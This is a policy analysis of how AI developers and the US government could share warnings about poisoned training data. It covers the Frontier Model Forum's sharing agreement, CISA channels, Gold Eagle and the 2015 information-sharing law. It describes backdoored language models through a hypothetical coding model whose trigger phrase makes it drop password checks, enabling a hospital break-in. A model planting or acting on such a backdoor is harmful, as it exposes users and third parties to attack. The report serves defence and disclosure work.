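Recipients may use what they learn for only nine purposes. The table lists them, with an example of how each might apply if one member warned the others about planted documents and their trigger phrase.

| Permitted use | Possible use of a poisoning warning |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Look for other pages by the same attacker |
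| Safe development of models | Fine-tune a model to respond normally to the trigger |
| Incident response | Plan in advance how to withdraw a poisoned model |
| Model evaluations | Add the trigger to the tests before release |
| Safeguards | Improve the filters for training data |
| Safety research | Study whether the backdoor survives later training |
| Safety guidance | Change internal rules about which datasets staff may use |
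| Monitoring and detection | Raise an alert when a request contains the trigger |
| Vulnerability assessments | Search the company's own data for the documents |

The Forum mentions data poisoning under safeguards. For nearly every item, it requires that the work serve safety and security.

The Frontier Model Forum defends the narrow scope as a way to bring together the people in each company who build defences, give them information they can act on, and keep them interested. The limits on use also protect the sender. A company that warns its rivals about a dangerous new capability also reveals how advanced its unreleased model is, and a collection of jailbreaks shows where its safety training is weak. Few companies would send such information to competitors who were free to use it in product planning or sales.

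The limits also make the exchange easier to defend under competition law, because the companies can show they have not agreed on anything commercial. But a limit on use is hard to enforce once people have read the message, because an engineer who learns which dataset a rival trained on can't forget it when choosing data for the next model. The Forum does not explain in its published accounts how it checks that members keep to the permitted uses, or what happens if one doesn't.

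### What the Forum has reported

In February 2026, nearly a year after the signing, the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for handling "dual-use" prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology or cybersecurity. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

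The Forum has not published the number of warnings members sent, any dates or any example of an improvement, and it has not described a poisoning case. Its February update says that members shared "the covered information". The agreement lists data poisoning only as an example of what members may share, so the update would be accurate even if members had shared only information about jailbreaks.

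Secrecy about the details is reasonable, since a published trigger phrase would help attackers. The Forum could still publish summary figures without revealing those details, such as how many poisoning warnings members had sent, how many recipients had found the same material in their own data, and how long they took to check. The best argument against this is that the group is so small that if the Forum reported a single poisoning case, journalists would ask all six companies whether it was theirs. The Forum could avoid this problem by combining several years of figures or reporting ranges.

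Longpre and colleagues found that developers seldom pass flaw reports to competitors, but they finished consulting experts only a few months after the signing. Their finding and the Forum's account can both be true if members share selected findings of their own but not the reports they receive from outsiders. The Forum has published nothing that obliges members to share those reports.

The 250-document study was a natural opportunity to use the agreement. Anthropic is a member, the study appeared about seven months after the signing, and its subject is one of the Forum's own examples. The Forum had already briefed other firms about Anthropic's jailbreak research. But there is no public record of an early warning about the study, so it is unclear whether the other five members heard about it before publication. The Forum also wants to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. Microsoft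 could have shared the code for its hidden-trigger scanner with the other members under the agreement, but neither Microsoft nor the Forum has said whether it did.

### Training data as a trade secret

Developers rarely disclose what they train on, because how they choose and clean data is part of what makes one model better than another. A full warning about poisoned data would reveal some of this, since it would include where the documents were, how they got past the filters and how the developer noticed them. Sharing a jailbreak reveals much less, because a jailbreak is a piece of text that anyone with access to the model can try. That may be one reason the Forum reports collections of jailbreaks but no poisoning cases.

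*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight of proposals for developers to slow down together, lists trade secrets as well as antitrust among the risks that companies would have to manage. Disclosure laws could slightly reduce the secrecy around training data. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, although a federal proposal would override it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A developer that has already publicly named a dataset reveals no secret by telling rivals that the dataset contains poison.

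When the poison is on the open web, a developer can avoid most of the problem by warning others without saying whether it trained on the planted text. The attacker wrote that text, so it isn't the developer's secret. The developer could send the text and the web addresses, and each recipient could search its own data. Sending only hashes would reveal even less, but they wouldn't match any document that a recipient's cleaning process had altered, just as LAION's hashes don't match resized pictures.

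This doesn't work nearly as well for data that a developer bought. If a contractor's employee planted examples in a fine-tuning dataset, the companies that most need a warning are the contractor's other customers. To warn them, the developer would have to name its supplier and probably describe what the supplier was working on.

### Reputation

Admitting to a backdoor is more embarrassing for a company than admitting to a jailbreak, because customers already assume that every chatbot can be jailbroken. Some may have built products on the backdoored model, and those who used it to write software would have to check that code. Customers would also want to know why the company failed to notice the backdoor.

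Confidentiality reduces this risk but does not remove it. Thousands of people work for the six members, some of them change employers, and a sales team could use a rumour that a competitor's model has a backdoor. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that information sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear competitive disadvantage, penalties or legal liability. The Forum could remove the sender's name before passing a warning on, but each recipient would know that it came from one of five other companies, and the writing or the type of data might well reveal which one.

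A company may also wait to share because it fears for its reputation. A developer that finds suspicious documents doesn't know at first whether its model learned anything from them, and it may want to finish testing before it tells anyone. But an early warning is far more useful to the recipients. If Cedar, the fictional company in the middle of a training run, hears about the documents this week, it can remove them and restart, but in three months it may already have a poisoned model. The developer could again limit the damage to its reputation by reporting only the attack and leaving out its own model until it knows more.

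### Free-riding

Searching for poisoned data is expensive, and a company that waits for others to do it gets the results for free. Suppose a thorough search of a popular dataset costs $3 million and the findings are worth $1 million to each of the six members. The search is worth doing because its findings are worth $6 million to the group, but any member that paid for it alone would lose $2 million. Each member therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay.

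The agreement does more to encourage members to share findings than to search for them. Once a company has paid for a search, sharing the results has few downsides beyond the commercial risks already described, and a small group that meets regularly can notice who never contributes. The Forum describes sharing as reciprocal and dependent on trust. But nothing it has published requires members to look for anything, so some may have no findings to share.

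Members could split the cost, paying $500,000 each in this example. The Forum has funded joint work before. Its executive director told a House subcommittee that it had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Joint funding would suit public datasets best. Each company would still have to search its private data itself, since none is likely to give the others access to it.

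A company could also free-ride in a more hostile way, by removing poisoned data from its own training set and letting rivals train on it. The temptation to do this depends on whether customers would blame the rival or lose confidence in AI products generally. After a serious incident they might do both, so even a selfish company has some reason to warn its rivals.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or otherwise agree to restrict competition, so company lawyers worry when rivals exchange confidential information. In 2014, the two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), addressed the closely related question of sharing cyber threat information. They said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing is "not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (quoted in Braverman,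 2014, *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*).

The agencies' reasoning depends on what the companies exchange. The Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement* states that threat information is usually technical and limited in kind, whereas information about prices, output or business plans can help companies avoid competing. The agencies also warned companies not to use security as a cover for fixing prices or allocating markets, according to the National Law Review.

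The statement reassured companies by explaining how the two agencies think, but it doesn't stop a competitor or customer from suing. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that the statement contained neither the safe harbour nor the protection from liability that many companies had wanted.

By that reasoning, a warning about poisoned data should usually be legally safe, because planted documents, trigger phrases and suspicious web addresses are technical details that don't help competitors set prices. The risk is that an engineer reporting 300 poisoned documents might add that the company is retraining and will release the model in March, which also tells rivals about a product launch. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from autumn 2026, places sharing release timing, training investment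 and the pace of development much closer to the legal line than sharing discrete threats and vulnerabilities. A sensible procedure would be to remove the schedule before sending the warning.

Officials took much the same view in September 2026, when AI executives were publicly discussing whether to slow down together. Mondaq collects their remarks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established firms from new ones. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Companies can also ask the department whether it would object to a planned arrangement. Jonathan Kanter, who previously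 held Woodward's job, said that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported the attempt. It is unclear whether the exemption will become law. The Bloomberg account does not list poisoning among the subjects covered, so a developer would have to treat it as a cyber threat to use the exemption.

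Not all the companies seem to think they need such a law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind required no antitrust waiver. But Meserole told Congress in June that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about antitrust and export control law. The debate was still going in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether competing firms need special protection if they coordinate the rollout of new capabilities for safety reasons. That question is much harder than whether one company may send another a list of poisoned web pages.

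Antitrust concerns therefore look like a weak excuse for withholding information about poisoning attacks, though they are a better reason to be careful about excluding smaller competitors. If the six largest developers regularly cleaned their data using warnings that nobody else received, the excluded companies could complain that the exchange made their products worse by comparison. Mondaq's advice to companies includes checking for such exclusionary effects.

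### When rivals do share: the exchange on distillation

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that in 2026 these three members were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. It is adversarial when someone does it without permission, usually by sending a commercial model huge numbers of questions and collecting the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several methods. In some, the copier tries to get the model to write out its reasoning step by step, which is especially good training material. In others, the copier asks the model to correct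 another model's reasoning or to explain how it would grade an answer. All of these requests can also be innocent, so a developer can't identify a copier from a single question.

Sharing information is useful because each company sees only the traffic to its own service. A set of accounts that looks like a busy research group to one company may look very different once three companies find that similar accounts are sending all of them the same kinds of questions.

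The Forum presents distillation as a safety problem because the student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The companies also have money at stake. The Hindustan Times, citing an anonymous source, reported that US officials estimated unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit every year. OpenAI had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of the practice, and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The American companies had not shown how much of the Chinese models' progress depended on it.

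Antitrust uncertainty limited this exchange, according to people who spoke to the newspaper. When three companies work together to keep a cheaper competitor from learning from their products, they may improve security, but they also protect their sales. Sharing a warning about poisoned documents carries less antitrust risk because it doesn't exclude any competitor. Yet the companies went ahead with the legally riskier exchange, which suggests that antitrust law is not the main obstacle to sharing warnings about poisoning.

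Different incentives are a better explanation. Distillation hurts all three companies in the same way and benefits an outside competitor, so none of them gains by letting it continue at another member's expense. However, a company that removes poison from its own data and says nothing may end up ahead of the others. Companies also have no reason to be embarrassed that their models were distilled, since people copy only good models.

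The evidence differs too. A company has records of who used its service and can suspend an account within minutes of receiving a tip, but poison is much harder to find and remove. Quite possibly, members have shared little about poisoning because they have found little. The lack of a public example doesn't show whether companies found nothing, never looked or kept quiet.

Some poisoning is similar enough to distillation that the same incentives to share information should apply. The Pravda network published its propaganda where any crawler could collect it, so every developer faced the same outside opponent. Developers can share a list of its websites without revealing their training methods. The Forum could start with cases like this one. The hardest case to share would be a backdoor that a single company discovers in a model it has already sold, particularly if the poisoned data came from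 a private supplier.

The Forum's publications reflect similar priorities. It has issued a brief on distillation, and in November 2026 it released a draft system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares this system to the standard severity scale for software flaws. According to *AI jailbreak* (Kumari), the framework is meant to give developers a common way to judge attempts to get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. No title on the Forum's list of publications, which runs to July 2026, mentions poisoning.

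### Who is outside

The agreement leaves out every other developer, including xAI and the Chinese companies, along with academic researchers, model hubs and the people who maintain datasets. This is tolerable for jailbreaks, because each developer has to protect its own model anyway. It works poorly for poisoning, because the people best placed to repair shared data are not members.

Suppose Birch and Cedar belonged to the Forum and Alder did not. Birch finds the 300 planted documents and tells Cedar, which removes them from its training data. Both companies are now safe from that backdoor. The volunteers still offer the poisoned dataset for download, Alder still distributes a model that leaves out password checks, and the hospital still uses a tool based on it. Next month a university downloads the dataset and trains another model on it.

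Cedar might want to warn the volunteers itself, but it is unclear whether the agreement allows this. The nine permitted uses concern what a recipient does to make its own systems safer or to advance safety research, and none clearly covers telling a third party. Cedar could ask Birch for permission, but a better rule would settle the question in advance, for example by letting any member notify a dataset maintainer unless the sender objects within a few days.

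Academics made or helped make many of the discoveries described so far, including the expired domains and the route into training data through comment sections. They can report a finding to one member, or to all six separately, but they have no way to learn what the members already know. Several of them may therefore spend months establishing something that a company's security team found the year before.

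In February 2026 the Forum announced that it intended to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier developers, and to create further channels for governments and others where necessary. In May it was still "working to expand" the exchange and exploring what it could properly share with governments. In June Meserole told Congress that the Forum had six members, all of them party to the agreement. The Forum's list of publications shows no new participants up to the end of July. The Forum had not announced a trial by then, though it may have begun one privately.

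Even the planned expansion would start with large companies. A developer with a security team and lawyers can join a confidential exchange fairly easily, but a volunteer who maintains a dataset may be unable to sign the agreement, let alone protect the shared information. Each new member also makes leaks more likely and free-riding harder to notice, so the Forum has some reason to expand slowly.

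Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a separate safety standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and follow the model of FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It is unclear whether it would deal with poisoning. A standards body could require its members to search their training data, which the Forum's voluntary agreement does not do.

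The Forum could help the volunteers who maintain datasets without admitting them as members. It could send them the identifiers of the planted documents and a suggested date for releasing the cleaned dataset, without naming the company that found the documents or saying whether any member had trained on them. If the Forum preferred not to contact the volunteers itself, it could give the same information to CERT/CC.

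## United States government channels: the CISA playbook, the planned AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

A developer outside the Frontier Model Forum can still send a warning through the US government. Officials can reach hospitals, banks and water companies that AI developers wouldn't know to contact, and a federal law protects companies that share certain kinds of security information. Since January 2025 the government has published instructions for reporting AI security problems, planned a sharing center for AI and opened a clearinghouse for software flaws. People use "AI threats" to mean both attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning, and attacks that use AI. The clearinghouse, which is the newest channel, mainly deals with what AI can do to other software.

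### What CISA asks companies to send

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published on 14 January 2025, gives AI developers and businesses that use their models voluntary guidance on sharing security information with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with private firms and other governments. People outside the partnership can also email the JCDC. Axios' *Codebook* (2025) explained at the launch that the guidance also mattered to companies that run models in their own applications, because attackers could break into any that failed to patch a newly discovered flaw.

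CISA asks its partners to share "early and often" because the root causes of AI security problems are hard to identify. This advice suits poisoning, since a developer might need months to prove which documents caused a backdoor. Partners can report a suspicion if they state how confident they are.

CISA's checklist covers how the sender detected the problem, which model and version it affects, who the victims are, what the sender has done about it, and who might be responsible. No item mentions poisoning by name, but several would apply to it. CISA asks for the type of attack on the AI system, what is known about the training dataset, and effects on the supply chain, including where data came from. It also asks for the adversarial prompt and the model's response. For Alder's coding model, those would be the trigger phrase and a login page with no password check. Other items, such as changed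 file extensions and unusual registry activity, come from ordinary malware investigations. A sender could leave these blank, because CISA accepts incomplete reports.

CISA has treated poisoning as a security problem outside the playbook. In May 2025 it joined the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies in issuing guidance on protecting AI data, which lists poisoning among the risks, according to JD Supra's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance*. The playbook, however, excludes fairness, ethics and "AI safety topics", by which CISA means risks to human life, health, property or the environment.

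Some poisoned models fall on both sides of that boundary. Alder's backdoor is plainly a security matter because it lets strangers into a website. If someone instead poisoned a medical model to recommend dangerous doses, the attack would endanger patients' health. CISA would presumably want to hear about the attack, but it leaves the sender to handle the danger to patients under the sender's own procedures.

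### Sharing labels and what CISA does next

Senders specify how widely recipients may share their information by marking it with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a convention that security teams use worldwide. The table applies the five labels to a warning about Alder's model.

| Label | Who may receive the information | What it would mean for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals the sender addressed | A CISA analyst could not pass the trigger phrase to Birch or Cedar |
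| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Cedar could search its training data but could not tell its customers |
| Amber | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need it | The maker of the hospital's tool could warn the hospital |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Security teams could circulate the phrase but not post it online |
| Clear | Anyone | The volunteers could put a notice on the dataset's page |

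If the sender marked the trigger phrase Amber, which seems the natural choice, Cedar would need the sender's permission to tell the volunteers who maintain the dataset, because they are neither its staff nor its clients. The sender could avoid this by writing a Clear version that names the dataset and the affected release, and an Amber version that adds the phrase. The labels rely on trust, and TLP itself provides no penalty for ignoring one.

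When a submission arrives, CISA combines it with other information, validates and analyses it, removes identifying details and adds context. It may then help disrupt the attacker's servers, identify and notify victims, or distribute information that helps others detect the attack. Anonymity is more useful here than in the Forum, which has only six members.

In most of the earlier cases, nobody notified the victims. For example, nobody appears to have contacted the people behind the 800 dataset downloads that Carlini and colleagues counted. CISA has the authority and contacts to notify victims, but it still has to identify them. Investigators can often trace malware's victims through the attacker's server, but they can't trace copies of Alder's model that way.

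CISA also has fewer people to do this work than when it wrote the playbook. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, more than a third of the workforce had left by the end of 2025. The White House said in November 2026 that CISA had added over 200 people to essential roles and expected over 400 more. Machine-learning experts, who are needed to validate poisoning reports, may be harder to replace than general staff. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes one bill that would bring AI specialists from universities, companies and national laboratories into CISA, and another that would create a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI.

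The White House has set up an AI task force without CISA. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts worry the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators if CISA stays out. It is unclear whether anyone has used CISA's playbook to report a poisoning attack.

### The AI-ISAC

Organisations in one sector, such as water, finance or healthcare, use an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) to exchange information about threats. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. It assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national cyber director's office in the White House.

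The center was still under discussion in February 2026. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that it was the subject of a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were considering several ways to divide leadership between government and industry, and they wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. The center does not appear to have launched by early November 2026, more than fifteen months after the plan.

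A private organization in Florida also uses the name AI-ISAC. It is separate from the center described in the Action Plan, so sending it a poisoning report does not notify the federal government.

#### Would existing centers do?

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing center, opposes creating a separate center for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up separate centers for phishing or customised malware. The government can already send any intelligence it has about AI-driven threats through trusted channels. IT-ISAC has forums for such threats, the sector centers exchange information through a national council, and each center knows how an attack would affect its own members.

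IT-ISAC would lose some of its role to a new center, but the objection about duplication is fair. A hospital is much more likely to read a warning from a healthcare center it already belongs to than one from an AI center it has never heard of. The comparison with phishing is less convincing for poisoning, because it treats AI as something attackers use, whereas a poisoning attacker targets the AI itself. Judging whether 300 suspicious documents matter requires knowing how training works, and a center for water companies has little reason to employ someone with that knowledge.

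The administration justifies the AI-ISAC by arguing that AI security affects every sector. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. Through it, AI companies could exchange information and brief officials, who could then alert businesses to new threats, including vulnerabilities in AI models. Andersen also wanted to design the center well enough that the industry would not later build "a separate, parallel group". In one sense, the industry already had such a group when he spoke, because the Frontier Model Forum's agreement was almost a year old.

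The two positions are compatible if the new center does only what the existing centers can't. It could confirm that a dataset contains poison, work out which models were probably trained on it, and send the result to the healthcare center to pass on to hospitals. That would help the people running affected models more than another exchange between large developers would. The volunteers who publish the dataset would still need access, and membership rules written for companies may exclude them.

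An August report urged the government to designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of protecting it, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). An AI-ISAC would then fit the usual pattern of one center per sector, and the designation would give AI companies access to more federal security services.

### Gold Eagle: flaws that AI finds

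Gold Eagle opened before the AI-ISAC. It is described as an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which sounds like the place to report a poisoned model. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. The White House (2026) announced its launch on 14 July as a joint effort of the Treasury, DHS through CISA, and the Department of War.

The government created the clearinghouse because advanced AI models can find software bugs faster than people can fix them. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes a senior official who said the clearinghouse would stop participants from duplicating work on the same vulnerabilities. Government and industry engineers would then confirm, rank and repair the flaws.

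The published descriptions concern flaws in software. According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the order was intended to coordinate work to identify, validate and fix software vulnerabilities. The law firm identifies three kinds of participant: companies that use AI models to test software, software makers that write the patches, and infrastructure operators that install them. A dataset maintainer has no obvious place in that arrangement. The White House announcement likewise refers to the nation's "software and networks", and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the subject as "AI-discovered software vulnerabilities".

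Gold Eagle appears to handle flaws that AI finds in software, and the public descriptions do not mention backdoors in models. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the participants include developers of open-source AI models, but it describes their task as sharing information about vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems have identified. That would include a bug in a program that loads model files, but it would include poisoned weights only if officials chose to treat them as software. Even then, officials would have to manage without a patch, which the process depends on.

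Gold Eagle might still deal with the effects of poisoning. If a software company had used Alder's model and shipped a product with a missing password check, an AI scanner could find the flaw and Gold Eagle could help get it patched. But this could happen without anyone asking which model had written the code, and the model would go on producing the same flaw for other customers.

A clearinghouse that uses AI to help repair widely used software would have good reason to check its own models for backdoors like AISLE's, which targeted the Linux kernel.

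According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle screens incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, a platform run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Someone who finds a poisoned dataset would probably do better to report it directly to CERT/CC, where people can consider an unusual report, than to submit it to Gold Eagle, whose filter is designed for software bugs.

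According to Mayer Brown, the government had not said at the launch which companies take part, how long findings stay among them, or whether a software maker may tell its customers about a flaw during that time. These gaps would be serious for a report of a poisoned model, because customers may need to stop using the model long before anyone can repair it.

The day after the launch, CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands published guidance on setting up disclosure programmes. The guidance is for software manufacturers and online service providers, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. It could be useful to many of the 96 AI companies for which Piao and colleagues found no way to report a flaw.

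### What the 2015 Act protects

Company lawyers will want to know what happens if a warning becomes evidence against the company that sent it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with part of that fear. People often shorten its name to CISA 2015, although it is a separate thing from the agency. Its protections apply in roughly this order:

1. The company checks whether its information counts as a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". Other information gets no protection under the Act, however useful it may be.
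2. It removes personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat.
3. It shares the rest for a cybersecurity purpose, with another company or with the government. DHS runs a process for submissions to federal agencies, and protection from lawsuits depends on using it, with some exceptions.
4. The Act then shields the act of sharing, overriding other laws that might forbid it.

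Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the main protections, including an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment of commercial information, and preservation of attorney-client privilege. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) adds that companies keep trade secret protection and that journalists and competitors cannot obtain the shared information through freedom of information laws. CISA's playbook notes a ban on using shared information in regulatory enforcement. The antitrust exemption already covers exchanges between competitors, so a new exemption would matter mainly for information that fails the first step.

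These protections are substantial, but they cover only the sharing of the warning. If Alder properly told CISA about its backdoor, nobody could successfully sue it for doing so, but the hospital could still sue over the break-in. The Act also can't stop customers from leaving once they hear about the backdoor, so it does little about the reputational reasons for silence.

#### Two lapses and a deadline in December

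Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it for a few months at a time.

| Dates | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force, with the renewal backdated to the original expiry |
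| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

Backdating protects companies that shared during the lapses, but they could not count on it at the time. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that the February renewal changed only the expiry date. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that trade groups warned that Gold Eagle depends on the Act and would be at risk without it.

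The lapses may have done less damage than the trade groups feared. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judged that the autumn 2025 lapse had little effect on actual sharing. Established partners may have kept sharing because they expected the law to be renewed. A developer deciding whether to report its first poisoned model has no habit of sharing to continue, and uncertainty about the law could be enough to make it wait.

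Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would do this, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It would also define AI and address its use for cybersecurity, which again concerns AI as a defender's tool and may not clarify the status of poisoned data. The Senate had not begun debating the bill by early November. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for homeland security, had held up earlier attempts at a long renewal because he wanted changes to protect free speech.

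### CIPAC and its successor

The Act protects pieces of information but does less to protect meetings where developers and officials discuss topics such as how the industry should screen web text. For such meetings, companies used to rely on the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS created in 2006 and ended in March 2025. Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings and open them to the public. CIPAC was exempt, so companies could describe their weaknesses to officials in private.

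CISA has since set up a replacement called ANCHOR-CI. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council that will exchange information and advise DHS. The framework will initially run for two years, and the DHS secretary can extend it.

ANCHOR-CI can restore the private meetings if the secretary exempts it from the open-meeting rules. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, under which the secretary may extend ANCHOR-CI, allows such exemptions for advisory bodies. It is unclear whether the secretary has granted one. Without it, companies would probably say little about a backdoor that hasn't been fixed.

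In February, Andersen said that the replacement would allow working groups on particular topics and include operators who had no clear place under CIPAC. AI developers could benefit from both changes, since AI is not yet a designated sector. But an advisory council is better suited to agreeing on a procedure than to sending an urgent warning.

### Is a poisoned document a "cyber threat indicator"?

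According to CISA's playbook, the Act covers AI-related information "to the extent the information qualifies". Congress wrote the definitions in 2015 and did not change them when it extended the Act.

The Act defines cyber threat indicators to include information needed to describe or identify a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, or any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat. It defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.

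The 300 documents behind Alder's backdoor probably qualify. The hospital's password check is a security control, and Alder's model helps an attacker remove it. Even if a court decided that weights are not software, Alder's method of collecting training text is a process, and the attacker exploited a weakness in it. Another developer would need the documents, their web addresses and the trigger phrase to recognise the same problem. The definition requires only that the weakness "could" help, so it probably doesn't matter that a document on a web page defeats no security control until a model learns from it and a programmer uses the result.

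The argument is much weaker for poison that changes a model's opinions. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulated, which made a model favour Boeing over Airbus, don't defeat a security control, so a developer would have to argue that they are part of a cybersecurity threat. The Act defines such a threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the system or its information. Skewing a model arguably damages its integrity, but the definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and those that only break a consumer service's terms. Satire on r/poisonai could fall under the first exclusion, and promotional comments that only break a website's rules could fall under the second. The Pravda network's operators may have no First Amendment rights if they are foreigners working abroad, but it is hard to call republishing propaganda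 on one's own website unauthorised.

A developer with doubts about the documents could instead share the filter that catches them. The Act's "defensive measures" include signatures and techniques that detect or reduce a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. This would work for Alder's documents, but a filter for pro-Boeing comments would raise the same difficulty as the comments themselves, because it would still have to detect a threat or vulnerability.

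The word "needed" also limits what a company should put in a warning. The warning can include the planted text and its location, which identify the attack. The rest of the developer's training data and its retraining schedule are usually not needed for that, and leaving them out keeps the warning within the definition and protects the developer's secrets.

No court appears to have ruled on how the Act applies to poisoned training data. DHS and the Justice Department publish guidance on what companies may share under it, and they could list a planted training document as an example. That would resolve much of cautious lawyers' doubt without a vote in Congress.

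## Reporting laws: when a poisoned model must be disclosed

All the channels described so far are voluntary for the developer. Several laws now require some reports, but those written for AI mostly apply after someone has been hurt. Cybersecurity laws can apply earlier, though it is unsettled whether they cover a model's weights.

### One backdoor, two versions of the facts

Suppose Alder has confirmed the backdoor that the student found in its released coding model. In the first version, as far as Alder knows, nobody has used the trigger phrase. In the second, an attacker inserts the phrase into a request by the hospital's programmers, gets into the patient website through the faulty login page and changes a prescription. The wrong dose seriously injures a patient.

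Suppose also that Alder used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the model, earns over $500 million a year, and sells a coding assistant that customers in Europe, the United States and China install on their computers, so that as many laws as possible apply. Many real developers would not meet all these conditions. The largest model in the 250-document study, for example, had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. At roughly six operations per weight per token, its training took about 2 × 10^22 operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold in the two American laws.

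### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act names data poisoning and requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. It does not require them to report a poisoned system. A provider is whoever develops a system and markets it under their own name. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or sorting emergency calls, and some that form part of regulated products.

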